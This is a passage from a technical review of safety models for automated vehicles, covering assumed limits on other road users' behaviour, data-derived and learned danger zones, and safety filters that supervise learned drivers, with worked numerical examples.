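| Another road user is alongside | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Another road user follows the ego vehicle | Strongest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses | Highest speed, fastest turn, longest response time |
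| A vehicle approaches from the front | Strongest acceleration, weakest braking, largest sideways wandering within its lane |
| A building or vehicle hides a road user at a junction | Strongest acceleration forwards and sideways, hardest braking, fastest turn |

Some of these limits are maxima and others are minima, because the ego vehicle is in danger if the car ahead brakes too hard or if the car behind brakes too gently.

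The standard leaves the values to the developer. One company can assume that the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and another can assume 10 m/s², and both can comply, although their cars would keep different gaps and handle different emergencies. The definition doesn't settle the choice either, because braking above 9 m/s² may have no measurable rate in three hours of recordings but a well-measured one in three million hours. How much risk a company accepts depends on the values it chooses, even though IEEE presented the draft as the only standard with a framework for acceptable risk.

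In early 2022 the working group knew of only two assumed limits on other road users' behaviour in existing regulations. Germany's rules for automated vehicles allow an automated vehicle to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN's rules on lane keeping classify any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but this threshold applies to the automated vehicle's own braking, so it is little guide to what the vehicle ahead may do.

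IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, with the same stated scope as the original. It also published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on choosing the missing values. According to IEEE (2025), the practice covers ways to find values that fit the context, update them as a situation develops, and check them by examining the safety model's output. A developer could, for example, assume different pedestrian speeds outside a school and beside a motorway. Checking the model's output would then show whether the car can still get past the school.

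### Three hours of traffic in Aachen

Recorded traffic seems the obvious source of values for these limits. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, followed the method of IEEE 2846 and, as far as they knew, were the first to extract the standard's limits from real data. They used uniD, a dataset of almost three hours of weekday traffic recorded by drone over a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. It includes 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

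Their program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, looked for four of the standard's situations around it, and stored the movements of the other road users involved. The largest value in each category became the limit. The table shows some of the results, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Largest observed value | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
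| Braking, when ahead of the ego vehicle | 0.95 m/s² (3) | 2.46 m/s² (132) | 1.94 m/s² (17) | 2.01 m/s² (328) |
| Acceleration, when behind it | 0.90 m/s² (2) | 1.79 m/s² (130) | 2.15 m/s² (20) | 2.66 m/s² (352) |
| Sideways speed, when beside it | 0.22 m/s (4,416) | 0 m/s (73) | 0 m/s (92) | 0.31 m/s (2,832) |
| Forward speed, when crossing the road | 8.24 m/s (1,464) | 13.13 m/s (173) | – | – |

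The hardest braking by any vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s², a fifth of what good tyres can do, presumably because nobody in these encounters had to make an emergency stop. If an engineer uses this value for the two cars at 14 m/s, the original distance formula gives a gap of zero, and the extra check for an ego vehicle with better brakes gives 1.5 m. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the ego vehicle can hit it after little more than half a second, at about 19 km/h.

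If a limit is set at the hardest braking observed in 328 encounters, and these and the next encounter all come independently from the same kind of traffic, each of the 329 is equally likely to contain the hardest braking. The next encounter therefore has a 1/329, or 0.3%, probability of exceeding the limit. At 95% confidence, the true rate of exceeding this particular limit could be as high as 0.9%. At 0.3%, an ego vehicle that follows ten different cars an hour would meet harder braking about once every 33 hours.

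Setting the limit at a percentile doesn't solve this. A 99th percentile is less sensitive to a single odd measurement, but by definition one encounter in a hundred exceeds it. Extrapolating to rarer behaviour has the same problem as extreme value theory, which is a shortage of data.

Some of the other values depend heavily on the method of extraction. The limit for cyclists' sideways speed is zero, although the same cyclists' position across the lane varied by up to 0.66 m. A car using this limit would assume that a cyclist beside it can never drift. The smallest deceleration of a following vehicle was 0.0001 m/s², which offers no protection. A minimum over all recorded braking mostly reflects moments when a driver barely touches the pedal. To be useful, it would have to come from moments when the driver behind needed to brake.

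Measurement noise can also create extreme values. The drone's camera took 25 frames per second. When acceleration is calculated directly from three successive positions, a one-centimetre error in the middle position changes the result by 12.5 m/s². Smoothing the positions removes such spikes, but too much smoothing would also flatten brief real braking. The pedestrian crossing at 8.24 m/s, about 30 km/h, could have been a very fast runner or a person on a scooter misclassified as a pedestrian.

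Certad and colleagues offer their values both for defining a vehicle's safety limits and for setting the starting conditions of tests. The values fit the second purpose much better, because they describe behaviour that a car on that campus will commonly meet, which a test of everyday driving should include.

### What a competent driver could avoid

Regulators can also base the limits on human ability, requiring an automated car to avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. The UN's Regulation 157 applies this rule to automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate within a motorway lane. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations.

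The hard case is a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. The original regulation requires the ego vehicle to avoid a collision if the other car keeps its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, and

time-to-collision > r / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here r is the closing rate. The regulation measures the time-to-collision when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by r gives the gap formula for an obstacle that keeps its speed, with a response time of 0.35 s and braking of 6 m/s². At a closing rate of 12 m/s, the automated car must avoid a collision in any cut-in that leaves a gap of more than 16.2 m.

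An annex describes the reference driver behind this idea. The driver notices a cut-in once the other car's centre is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. Deceleration then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). At a closing rate of 12 m/s, the gap shrinks by 13.8 m before braking starts, 6.7 m while the braking builds up and 6.2 m after that, or 26.8 m in total.

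The two distances are closer than they look, because hers is measured from an earlier moment. Suppose the other car is 1.9 m wide, drives in a 3.5 m lane and moves sideways at 1 m/s. It then takes about 0.7 s to get from where she notices it to the point the formula uses, and the gap shrinks by 8.7 m in that time. She would need about 18 m at the later point, slightly more than the formula's 16.2 m.

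Later amendments added a second driver model, which eases off before a cut-in becomes critical. Both models separate cut-ins that the car must handle from those it can't be expected to handle. This makes the requirement testable on a track, but the dividing line is based on what a good human driver can manage. Other drivers sometimes cut in closer than that, and a car built exactly to this line would still collide in those cases.

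### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Governments voted twice on identical rules because two international agreements on vehicle standards have different members. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the parties voting under the 1958 agreement were unanimous. Countries in that agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada were among the 13 countries that added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

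As of early October 2026, Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will consider it adopted after six months unless enough parties object. The secretary of the responsible working party expects it to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it would take effect about one month after the vote, which is inconsistent with the six-month period.

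The rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and other test environments are credible, and demonstrate that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also equip their vehicles to record safety data, monitor them on the road and report on their performance. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

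A manufacturer presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, stresses that the draft sets no single numerical threshold for performance. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A company that assumes a limit of 8 m/s² for the car ahead would therefore probably have to defend that limit in its safety case.

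The regulation does list behaviour to consider. One of its annexes describes the possible behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. The guidance on what counts as sufficient evidence was also unfinished, with a restructured version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

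### Checking limits against recordings

Whatever the source of a limit, engineers can test it on recorded traffic. In a conformance test, they take a road user's measured state at one moment, calculate the reachable set for a later moment and check whether the position recorded then lies inside it. Suppose a car is driving at 14 m/s and the model limits its braking to 8 m/s². After one second it must be at least 10 m further along the lane. If the recording shows it at 9.2 m, it has braked at 9.6 m/s² on average, and the limit is too low. If the recorded position is uncertain by 10 cm, only a value below 9.9 m should count as a violation.

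One clear violation refutes the model. The methods for reachset-conformant models from the first section use this test to choose limits, by searching for the smallest uncertainty with which the model still contains all the recorded motions. The result has the same weakness as the maximum from Aachen, because it depends on the most extreme motion that happened to be recorded.

### Limits with a stated error rate

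Conformal prediction sets a limit in much the same way as Mootz and colleagues' safety filter sets its threshold. It accepts that some behaviour will fall outside the limit and controls how often this happens. It works with any predictor, including a neural network. Suppose a network predicts where a car will be in two seconds. Engineers apply it to n recorded scenes that it wasn't trained on and measure how far off it was each time. To allow an error rate of δ, they sort the n distances and take the one at position

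k = (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

With 999 scenes and an error rate of 1%, the limit is the 990th smallest distance between the predicted and actual positions. If that distance is 3 m, the ego vehicle avoids a circle of radius 3 m around each predicted position. For a whole path, engineers use the largest error along the path, so the guarantee covers all points at once.

The new car has at least a 99% probability of being inside the circle if the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, though the circle will be larger. Taking the maximum of 328 cases, as in Aachen, is the special case with an error rate of 1/329.

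The 99% is an average over all scenes, which limits its value for safety. If sudden cut-ins make up 1% of the scenes, the circles can miss every one of them and still meet the 99% guarantee.

Another version adjusts the circle while driving. To target an error rate of 1%, the vehicle could enlarge the radius by 99 cm each time the other car ends up outside the circle and shrink it by 1 cm each time the car stays inside. The radius stays roughly level only if one prediction in a hundred misses, so the long-run error rate approaches 1% even when traffic changes, as long as prediction errors stay bounded. However, the radius grows only after the other car has done something unexpected.

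### Learning the shape of the danger zone

A circle around one predicted path wastes space when a car may either go straight or turn, because it has to cover both possibilities and everything in between. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to directly predict the area that a car may occupy.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving*, train a network to predict an ellipse for each future moment. Training penalises the network when the road user's true position falls outside the ellipse, and also penalises the ellipse's area. The relative weight of the two penalties determines how cautious the predictions are. The table shows four settings, tested on traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad collection.

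| Setting | Positions covered after 1 s | Area after 1 s | Positions covered after 4 s | Area after 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty for area | 92.1% | 1.0 m² | 71.8% | 6.1 m² |
| Medium penalty for area | 96.9% | 2.5 m² | 81.1% | 13.4 m² |
| Weak penalty for area | 99.4% | 7.3 m² | 91.6% | 37.0 m² |
| Weak penalty for area, harsher penalty for misses | 99.8% | 16.7 m² | 96.2% | 96.5 m² |

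Raising coverage after four seconds from 81% to 96% takes about seven times the area. A circle based only on tyre grip, assuming accelerations of up to 10 m/s², has an area of 79 m² after one second and about 20,000 m² after four, ignoring the road's edges. The learned ellipses are far smaller because they exclude movements that drivers rarely make.

In these percentages, a road user counts as covered when its position, a single point, lies inside the ellipse, so a car's front corner may still stick out. In a planning test with 150 scenarios, adding the ellipses reduced collisions from 15 (10%) to 8 (5.3%), but these numbers are too small to rule out chance.

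*FloCOS* (Dong, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, requiring the whole vehicle to stay inside the predicted area at every tenth of a second. Its network uses one second of history to predict the next two, and describes the area as a union of eight polygons. The polygons can be separate, so the free space between a possible turn and a possible straight path stays available. Training penalises the worst misses and the area of the whole union.

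They compared the method with eight others on 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's open motion dataset, adapting each of the others to the task. In each scenario, they also inserted an ego vehicle that had to complete an interaction while avoiding the predicted areas. The table shows five of the nine methods, with the predicted area in multiples of the vehicle's footprint.

| Method | Vehicle covered for 2 s | Average area | Interactions completed |
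|---|---|---|---|
| FloCOS | 99.3% | 3.1 | 85.6% |
| Ellipses by Shao and colleagues | 98.8% | 4.0 | 59.1% |
| Sets based on traffic rules | 83.3% | 8.6 | 3.1% |
| Shapes fitted by conformal prediction | 81.5% | 4.7 | 10.7% |
| Calibrated regions from a trajectory predictor (FORCE-OPT) | 69.7% | 2.2 | 85.2% |

The sets based on traffic rules should contain every car that keeps to the assumed rules and physical limits, yet they missed one vehicle in six. Either many drivers broke the assumptions or the adaptation to this dataset made the sets worse, and the overall figures don't show which. The error rate chosen in calibration determines whether 81.5% is below the coverage guaranteed for the conformal shapes. FORCE-OPT completed almost as many interactions as FloCOS, although its predictions left out part of the vehicle in three scenarios out of ten. This can happen because the ego vehicle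 may, by chance, never enter the part that the prediction missed.

The 99.3% was measured and is not guaranteed. With 7 misses in 1,000 scenarios, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%, even for traffic of exactly this kind. If every two seconds of driving were like a test scenario, a 0.7% miss rate would mean about 13 misses per hour for each neighbouring car. Ordinary driving is probably easier, and most misses would do no harm.

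The background vehicles in the planning test also replayed their recorded paths, so they couldn't react to the ego vehicle. Dong and colleagues ran two more tests with small mobile robots, one of a head-on encounter and one of a cut-in, and saw no collisions. The other robot followed a fixed path and broadcast its exact position, unlike a human driver.

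## What happens when a reduced model supervises a learned driver?

Limits on other road users' behaviour determine which actions are safe, and staying parked is safe under all of them. To get anywhere, the ego vehicle also has to choose well among the safe actions, which learned systems can be good at. Engineers can therefore let a learned driver, usually a neural network with rich inputs such as camera images, propose each action. A safety filter, or shield, checks the proposal against a reduced model and substitutes a safe action if the check fails. The safety argument then depends on the filter and its measurements, not on what the network has learned.

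### One decision, step by step

Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane. The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s, makes a decision every half-second and can brake at 6 m/s². One decision cycle goes as follows:

1. An object detector finds the stationary car in the camera image and measures a gap of 16 m. It may be wrong by up to 1 m, so the filter counts on only 15 m.
2. The learned driver receives the whole image and proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s².
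3. The filter calculates where the ego vehicle would stop if it accelerated for half a second and then braked. It would cover 5.25 m, reach 11 m/s and need another 10.1 m to stop, or 15.3 m in total.
4. Because 15.3 m is more than 15 m, the filter rejects the proposal and substitutes another action.
5. The vehicle carries out that action, and the next cycle begins half a second later.

In general, the filter accepts an acceleration a if

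g − ε > v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)² / (2b)

Here g is the measured gap, ε the largest measurement error, v the speed, T the time between decisions and b the braking rate. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) use an equivalent check as their simplest example in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. They verify such rules with KeYmaera X, the proof assistant that Strauss and Mitsch used for RSS.

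Filters differ in what they substitute for an unsafe action. A filter can pick at random among the safe actions, brake as hard as possible, or take the safe action closest to the learned driver's proposal. In the example, holding speed would be safe because it needs only 13.3 m, but the closest safe action is an acceleration of about 1.7 m/s². A filter can also run the check first, so that the learned driver chooses only among actions that pass.

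### Crashes prevented and speed lost

Hunt and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm with and without a safety filter in four simple simulated environments. If an action fails the filter's check, the filter replaces it with a safe one chosen at random. The learned driver uses the whole image, but the filter uses only the positions of objects that the driver must not hit. The researchers trained their object detector on artificial scenes, made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. The table shows medians over at least four training runs.

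| Task | Unsafe actions, no filter | Unsafe actions, filter | Final reward, no filter | Final reward, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting some objects and avoiding others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following a car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up litter among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The filter blocked every unsafe action, even at the start of training, and barely reduced reward. In the litter task, hitting an obstacle makes new litter appear, so a driver can earn reward by hitting obstacles and then clearing up the litter. The filter prevents this without anyone having to find the right penalty. However, the graphics are far simpler than a real street scene, and the reported figures are for unsafe actions, not collisions.

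Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, tested a filter in simulated city traffic, where buildings hide parts of the junctions. They divide the road ahead into equal sections. For each section, the reduced state contains the times at which another road user will arrive and leave, whether a junction begins or ends there, and who has priority. If another road user has priority and the ego vehicle has almost reached the last point where it can stop, the filter brakes at 7 m/s². The ego vehicle also assumes that there is a stationary car at the edge of the nearest hidden area.

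The table compares six drivers across 1,000 runs and gives speeds relative to the first driver's. The paper reports collisions divided by average speed, so the collision counts in the table are approximate conversions.

| Driver | Filter | Average speed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on time-to-collision | No | 100% | 121 |
| The same, but creeping forward at hidden junctions | No | 87% | 51 |
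| Accelerates whenever it is below 50 km/h | Yes | 95% | 3 |
| Car-following rules | Yes | 95% | 2 |
| Learned on large random road networks | Yes | 82% | 2 |
| Learned on one small road network | Yes | 83% | 1 |

The large drop in collisions comes with the filter and its reduced state, not with learning. The third driver never chooses to brake, yet it had only 3 collisions. Haritz and colleagues describe their best learned driver as 42.5% better than the car-following rules with the same filter, but the difference is one collision instead of two. They also report that the learned drivers caused none of the collisions they were in. Learning did make the driving smoother, with less than half the acceleration, relative to speed, of the driver that always accelerates.

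The braking rule applies only while the car can still stop. At 10 m/s, the car needs 7.1 m to stop. If a cyclist with priority appears when the car is 6 m from her path, the rule as written doesn't trigger the brakes, even though braking would reduce the impact.

### Many road users at once

A filter can't store the safe actions for every possible combination of road users. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, therefore split a busy T-junction into standard encounters, each with the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian. Dividing positions into steps of 2 m and speeds into steps of 2 m/s gives about 23 million states. A computer calculates in advance the probability of crossing the junction safely for each state and each of four accelerations. The learned driver may use only accelerations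 whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If none does, the vehicle uses the safest one.

At the junction, the ego vehicle evaluates every pair of one car and one pedestrian and uses the lowest probability. It always includes one car and one pedestrian that it can't see, in case they emerge from a hidden area. Five neural networks estimate where such road users might be.

Bouton and colleagues report that with the filter, the learned driver had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. Without it, a learned driver penalized for every collision still crashed more often than a rule-based driver. In the busiest scene, the learned drivers crossed about twice as fast as the rule-based ones, with or without the filter. In scenes with only one or two other road users, all the drivers took similar times.

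Even with no collisions in 10,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,300 at 95% confidence. The simulated road users behaved as the filter's model assumed, so the test couldn't reveal errors in that model. The filter uses the lowest safety probability among the encounters, which can overestimate overall safety. If ten encounters are independent and each is safe with 99% probability, the chance that all ten go well is about 90%, but the filter would still use 99%. Bouton and colleagues worry more that always acting on the least safe encounter could make the car too cautious in a crowd.

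The filter in Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* computes a reachable set for each road user and forbids the ego vehicle from entering any of them. It doesn't need to split the scene into encounters, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of road users. If a road user breaks an assumed limit, for instance by speeding, the filter adjusts its assumptions about them.

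The learned driver proposes two seconds of motion, and the filter searches for the plan closest to that proposal that avoids the forbidden areas. The plan must also end in a state from which the ego vehicle can keep a safe distance indefinitely. If the filter finds no new plan in the next cycle, the ego vehicle continues with the old one. If that plan ends before the filter finds another, the vehicle brakes or accelerates as hard as it can, depending on whether the danger is ahead or behind.

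They tested this on 2,816 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, each time replacing one recorded car with the ego vehicle. They first gave the filter random actions, which is a hard test. The ego vehicle never caused a collision, but another vehicle caused one in 11.5% of the scenes. Many of these collisions may have happened because the other cars repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react to the ego vehicle.

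Wang and Althoff then trained a learned driver with and without the filter. Without it, the driver crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of training. With it, the driver never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned faster.

They also tested the filter from Wang's earlier motorway planner, which assumes that cars ahead brake as hard as possible but stay in their lanes. When they extended its planning horizon from 0.04 s to 4 s, the ego vehicle caused more crashes, whereas with the new filter it still caused none. A longer horizon gives other cars more time to change lanes.

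However, the new filter was too slow for real use. One check took 473 ms on average on a server processor, but the vehicle had to make a new plan every 400 ms. Wang and Althoff say faster code would help.

### Learning the model or the safety score

The filters described so far depend on people to specify how other road users may move. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this from samples instead. They learn only the probabilities that matter for safety and give each a range to account for limited data. The filter assumes the worst probabilities within those ranges.

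Suppose a driver's total crash probability may not exceed 1%. A certain action sometimes leads to a state with a 20% crash probability and is otherwise harmless. In 100 samples, the action led to the dangerous state twice. A filter that treats this 2% frequency as exact calculates a crash probability of 0.4% and permits the action. But at 95% confidence, the true frequency could be as high as 7%, which would give a crash probability of 1.4%, so the robust filter blocks the action. If the state occurs 20 times in 1,000 samples, the upper limit falls to 3.1% and the crash probability to 0.6%, so the robust filter permits the action.

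Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy the filter permits keeps to the overall risk limit. The filter enforces this limit by carrying the remaining risk from one decision to the next.

The tests covered media streaming and two kinds of game, but not driving. Filters that treated the estimates as exact often broke the risk limit when samples were scarce, while the robust filters kept to it. With few samples, however, the robust filters yielded a lower reward. In one game, the ranges were at first too wide to build a filter. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure small violation rates precisely.

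The method needs samples of every action in every state. The standard encounter at the T-junction has 23 million states and four actions, so taking 1,000 samples of each action in each state would require 92 billion samples. Nobody can put real drivers into chosen situations that often, and a guarantee based on samples from a simulator would apply only to the simulator.

*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) builds the safety check into the learned driver instead of adding a filter. Its network detects road users from camera and lidar data, selects 128 candidate paths from a set of 256 and predicts how the other road users would move if the ego vehicle took each path. It estimates the probability of no collision with each road user at each of eight moments over the next four seconds. It multiplies these probabilities, combines the result with scores for progress, comfort and staying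 on the road, and chooses the path with the highest total.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded traffic in which other road users only follow their recorded paths, SafeDrive's chosen path led to a collision in 61 of 12,146 scenes, or 0.5%. Without the separate estimates for each road user, the rate was about 0.8%. On a second benchmark of 220 safety-critical simulated routes, where the ego vehicle's actions affect what happens next, SafeDrive had a success rate of 42.4%, compared with 35.0% for the next-best system.

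Scoring each road user separately shows which ones the network rates as dangerous, and when. But the scores only rank the paths, so the network still chooses one even if all 128 are dangerous. The product of the scores is also not a reliable crash probability, because the risks at successive moments are related. With 20 road users and eight moments, the product has 160 factors, so it falls to 85% even if each factor is 99.9%. Kim and colleagues state that their scores are not formal safety guarantees.

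### What each design can claim

| Design | Claim | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues | The system never enters an unsafe state | The detector stays within its error limit, and the motion model covers all real motion |
| Wang and Althoff | The ego vehicle never causes a collision | Other road users keep to the assumed limits and traffic rules |
| Bouton and colleagues | Each standard encounter is safe with a chosen probability | Real traffic has the probabilities in the model |
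| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The risk stays below a limit, with stated confidence | The samples come from the system that the filter will supervise |
| Haritz and colleagues | Few collisions in simulation | Real traffic resembles the simulation |
| Kim and colleagues | Fewer collisions on a benchmark | Real traffic resembles the benchmark |

The strongest claims require the strongest assumptions, and one driver who brakes harder than the model's limit violates the conditions in the first two rows. A probabilistic model can include such a driver as a rare case. SafeDrive can be useful without a fixed limit, but its measured collision rate of 0.5% applies only to scenes like those in the benchmark.

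### Too many interventions

A common objection is that filters override harmless driving, and the motorway recordings support it. In 16.5% of the scenes, Wang and Althoff's filter found no safe motion along the road even from the starting position, which a human driver had been in. They removed these scenes before training. A filter on a real motorway can't skip such situations, so it would often have to brake where people drive on.

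Some of this caution comes from following distances that people ignore, and some from mathematical approximations. To make the calculation fast enough, Wang and Althoff replace the set of safe positions and speeds with a simpler shape inside it that covers about 92% of its area. The filter therefore rejects some states that are safe even in its own model.

Hunt and colleagues prove that their filter removes no safe policy. A learning algorithm that would find the best policy without the filter will find the best safe policy with it. This limits the performance lost to the filter itself, but "safe" here means safe in the model. If the model assumes that pedestrians can run at 12 m/s, the best safe policy may still be for the car to wait at the kerb.

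In simulations by Haritz and colleagues, the filtered car-following driver was only 5% slower than the unfiltered driver that had 121 collisions.

### A driver that relies on its filter

If the filter corrects every mistake, a learned driver has little reason to avoid making them. This is partly why Hunt and colleagues replace unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones. If the filter always replaced an unsafe action with the same safe one, the two would have identical results in training, and the driver couldn't learn to prefer the safe one. Random replacements make the results of unsafe actions less predictable, so the driver will probably learn to avoid them. Haritz and colleagues instead penalise the driver when the filter has to brake for it, with a larger penalty for harder braking.

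Bouton and colleagues reward their filtered driver for reaching its goal but don't penalize it for collisions, because the filter already prevents them in training. If the filter were removed, nothing the driver learned would make it stop for a pedestrian.

The learned driver's reliance on the filter is harmful only when the filter fails, because the driver is then a much weaker backup than it appears to be. Engineers could measure this reliance by switching off the filter in simulation after training and counting the collisions.

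### Objects that the filter doesn't detect

The filter in the first example allows for a measurement error of 1 m. If the error is 2 m, the stationary car is 14 m away, but the filter still permits accelerating at about 1.7 m/s², after which the ego vehicle needs a total of 15 m to stop. Even if it brakes at its limit from the next cycle on, it hits the car at about 3.5 m/s (12 km/h). If the detector misses the car, the filter permits any acceleration.

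Hunt and colleagues' proof assumes that neither happens. They say absolute safety is challenging when perception is untrusted, and suggest making the detector more robust against inputs designed to fool it. Haritz and colleagues note that their reduced state requires correct speeds, distances and predictions of where others will turn, which would take considerable effort to obtain on a real road.

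Bouton and colleagues simulated faulty sensors, including a 10% chance of missing a visible road user. If such misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 1 in 100,000, and a system that uses earlier images can fill in most of the gaps. But real misses may not be independent, because a detector that doesn't recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume may miss her in every image.

End-to-end systems don't avoid this problem. SafeDrive discards low-confidence detections before it estimates collision risks, so its check for individual road users leaves out anyone whose detection was discarded. With a separate filter, engineers can at least use a different sensor, such as radar, which may detect what the learned driver's camera misses. The filter's task is also easier, because it has to locate objects but not infer road users' intentions.

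### From simulation to the road

None of these six papers reports a trial of its complete system on a public road. Two of them, one by Wang and Althoff and one by Kim and colleagues, use recordings of real traffic. The other four use simulators or games, which researchers can run millions of times, but the road users in them behave as programmed.

Physical tests can reveal errors that a simulation shares with the filter. Tests of Leung and colleagues' experimental car, X1, revealed a steering delay that a simulator using the filter's own steering model would not have shown.

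RSS and the Safety Force Field were introduced in papers by their own developers. These papers present formulas and arguments but don't compare crash rates with and without a filter. A fair comparison would need similar vehicles on similar roads, some with the filter active and others with it only recording when it would have intervened.

The closest evidence from everyday traffic comes from automatic emergency braking, in which a reduced model supervises a human driver. PARTS found that vehicles with it had about half as many crashes into the vehicle ahead. The result may not apply to learned drivers, because most people learned to drive without emergency braking, while a network trained with a filter may depend on it from the start.

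## How does one choose a model for a given driving situation, and how does the choice fail?

A safety filter prevents only the collisions that its reduced model can represent, so engineers have to choose a model for each kind of situation the ego vehicle will meet. They can do this in seven steps:

1. Name the collision to avoid: who could touch whom, and where.
2. Fix the fallback manoeuvre and find the last moment at which it still works.
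3. List the variables that could change the verdict from safe to unsafe.
4. Set limits on how fast those variables can change.
5. Check on recorded traffic whether real road users stay within the limits.
6. Count how often the model makes the ego vehicle brake or wait needlessly.
7. Add a variable only where one of these two tests fails.

Step 3 covers only omissions that could turn "safe" into "unsafe", because those may get people hurt. If a model omits something that could only turn "unsafe" into "safe", the ego vehicle just loses time. For example, an oncoming car's indicator may show that the car will turn off before it reaches the ego vehicle's path. A first version of the model can ignore the indicator, because the only result is that the ego vehicle waits for a car that never arrives.

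### An unprotected left turn

At an unprotected left turn, no signal stops oncoming traffic for the turning vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle waits with its front bumper 5 m short of the oncoming lane and must drive 15 m for its rear bumper to clear that lane. Accelerating from standstill at 2 m/s², it needs √(2 × 15 / 2) ≈ 3.9 s.

The ego vehicle must avoid colliding with an oncoming road user in the conflict zone, where their routes cross. Before it sets off, its fallback is to stay put. The turn is safe if no other road user can reach the zone before the ego vehicle has left it. The table shows how far away an oncoming road user must be for the turn to be safe.

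| Oncoming road user | Time to clear | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 14 m/s that holds its speed | 3.9 s | 54 m |
| Car at 14 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s², but only up to 17 m/s | 3.9 s | 64 m |
| Car at 14 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² | 3.9 s | 69 m |
| Car at 17 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² | 3.9 s | 81 m |
| Cyclist at 5 m/s who accelerates at 1 m/s², in a 2 m cycle lane beyond the car lane | 4.1 s | 29 m |
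| Car at 17 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s², in a second lane 3.5 m wide | 4.3 s | 92 m |

For a turn across a single oncoming lane, the model needs only the distance and speed of the nearest car and a limit on its acceleration. Even a faster car behind it can't arrive first without overtaking. The model includes speed because, with 75 m of free road, the turn is safe if the nearest car is doing 14 m/s but unsafe if it is doing 17 m/s. Engineers could leave speed out by assuming every car is doing 17 m/s, but the ego vehicle would then always need 81 m of free road.

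A rule based only on the oncoming car's travel time works less well than one that uses its distance and speed separately. In 3.9 s, an oncoming car that accelerates as hard as the ego vehicle travels exactly 15 m farther than one that holds its speed. At speed v, it must therefore be at least 3.9 s + (15 m)/v away, measured in travel time at its present speed. A fixed threshold of 5 s is long enough above 13.3 m/s but too short below that speed. For example, a car 5 s away at 8 m/s is 40 m away, but under the model it should be at least 46 m away.

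The limit in the third row is generous, since a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole 3.9 s goes from 14 to almost 22 m/s (78 km/h). Capping its speed at 17 m/s reduces the distance by 5 m, but the guarantee no longer covers anyone driving faster.

Using the fallback better reduces the required gap further. The ego vehicle can still stop short of the oncoming lane if it brakes at 6 m/s² within 1.9 s of setting off, so it can start with less than 69 m free and check the oncoming car again at 1.9 s. If the car has held 14 m/s, it has come 27 m closer, and the ego vehicle needs another 31 m to finish the turn safely even if the car now speeds up. A starting gap of 58 m is therefore enough. If the car has already sped up by the second check, the ego vehicle stops before the lane. A real vehicle would have to make the second check earlier to allow for its response time.

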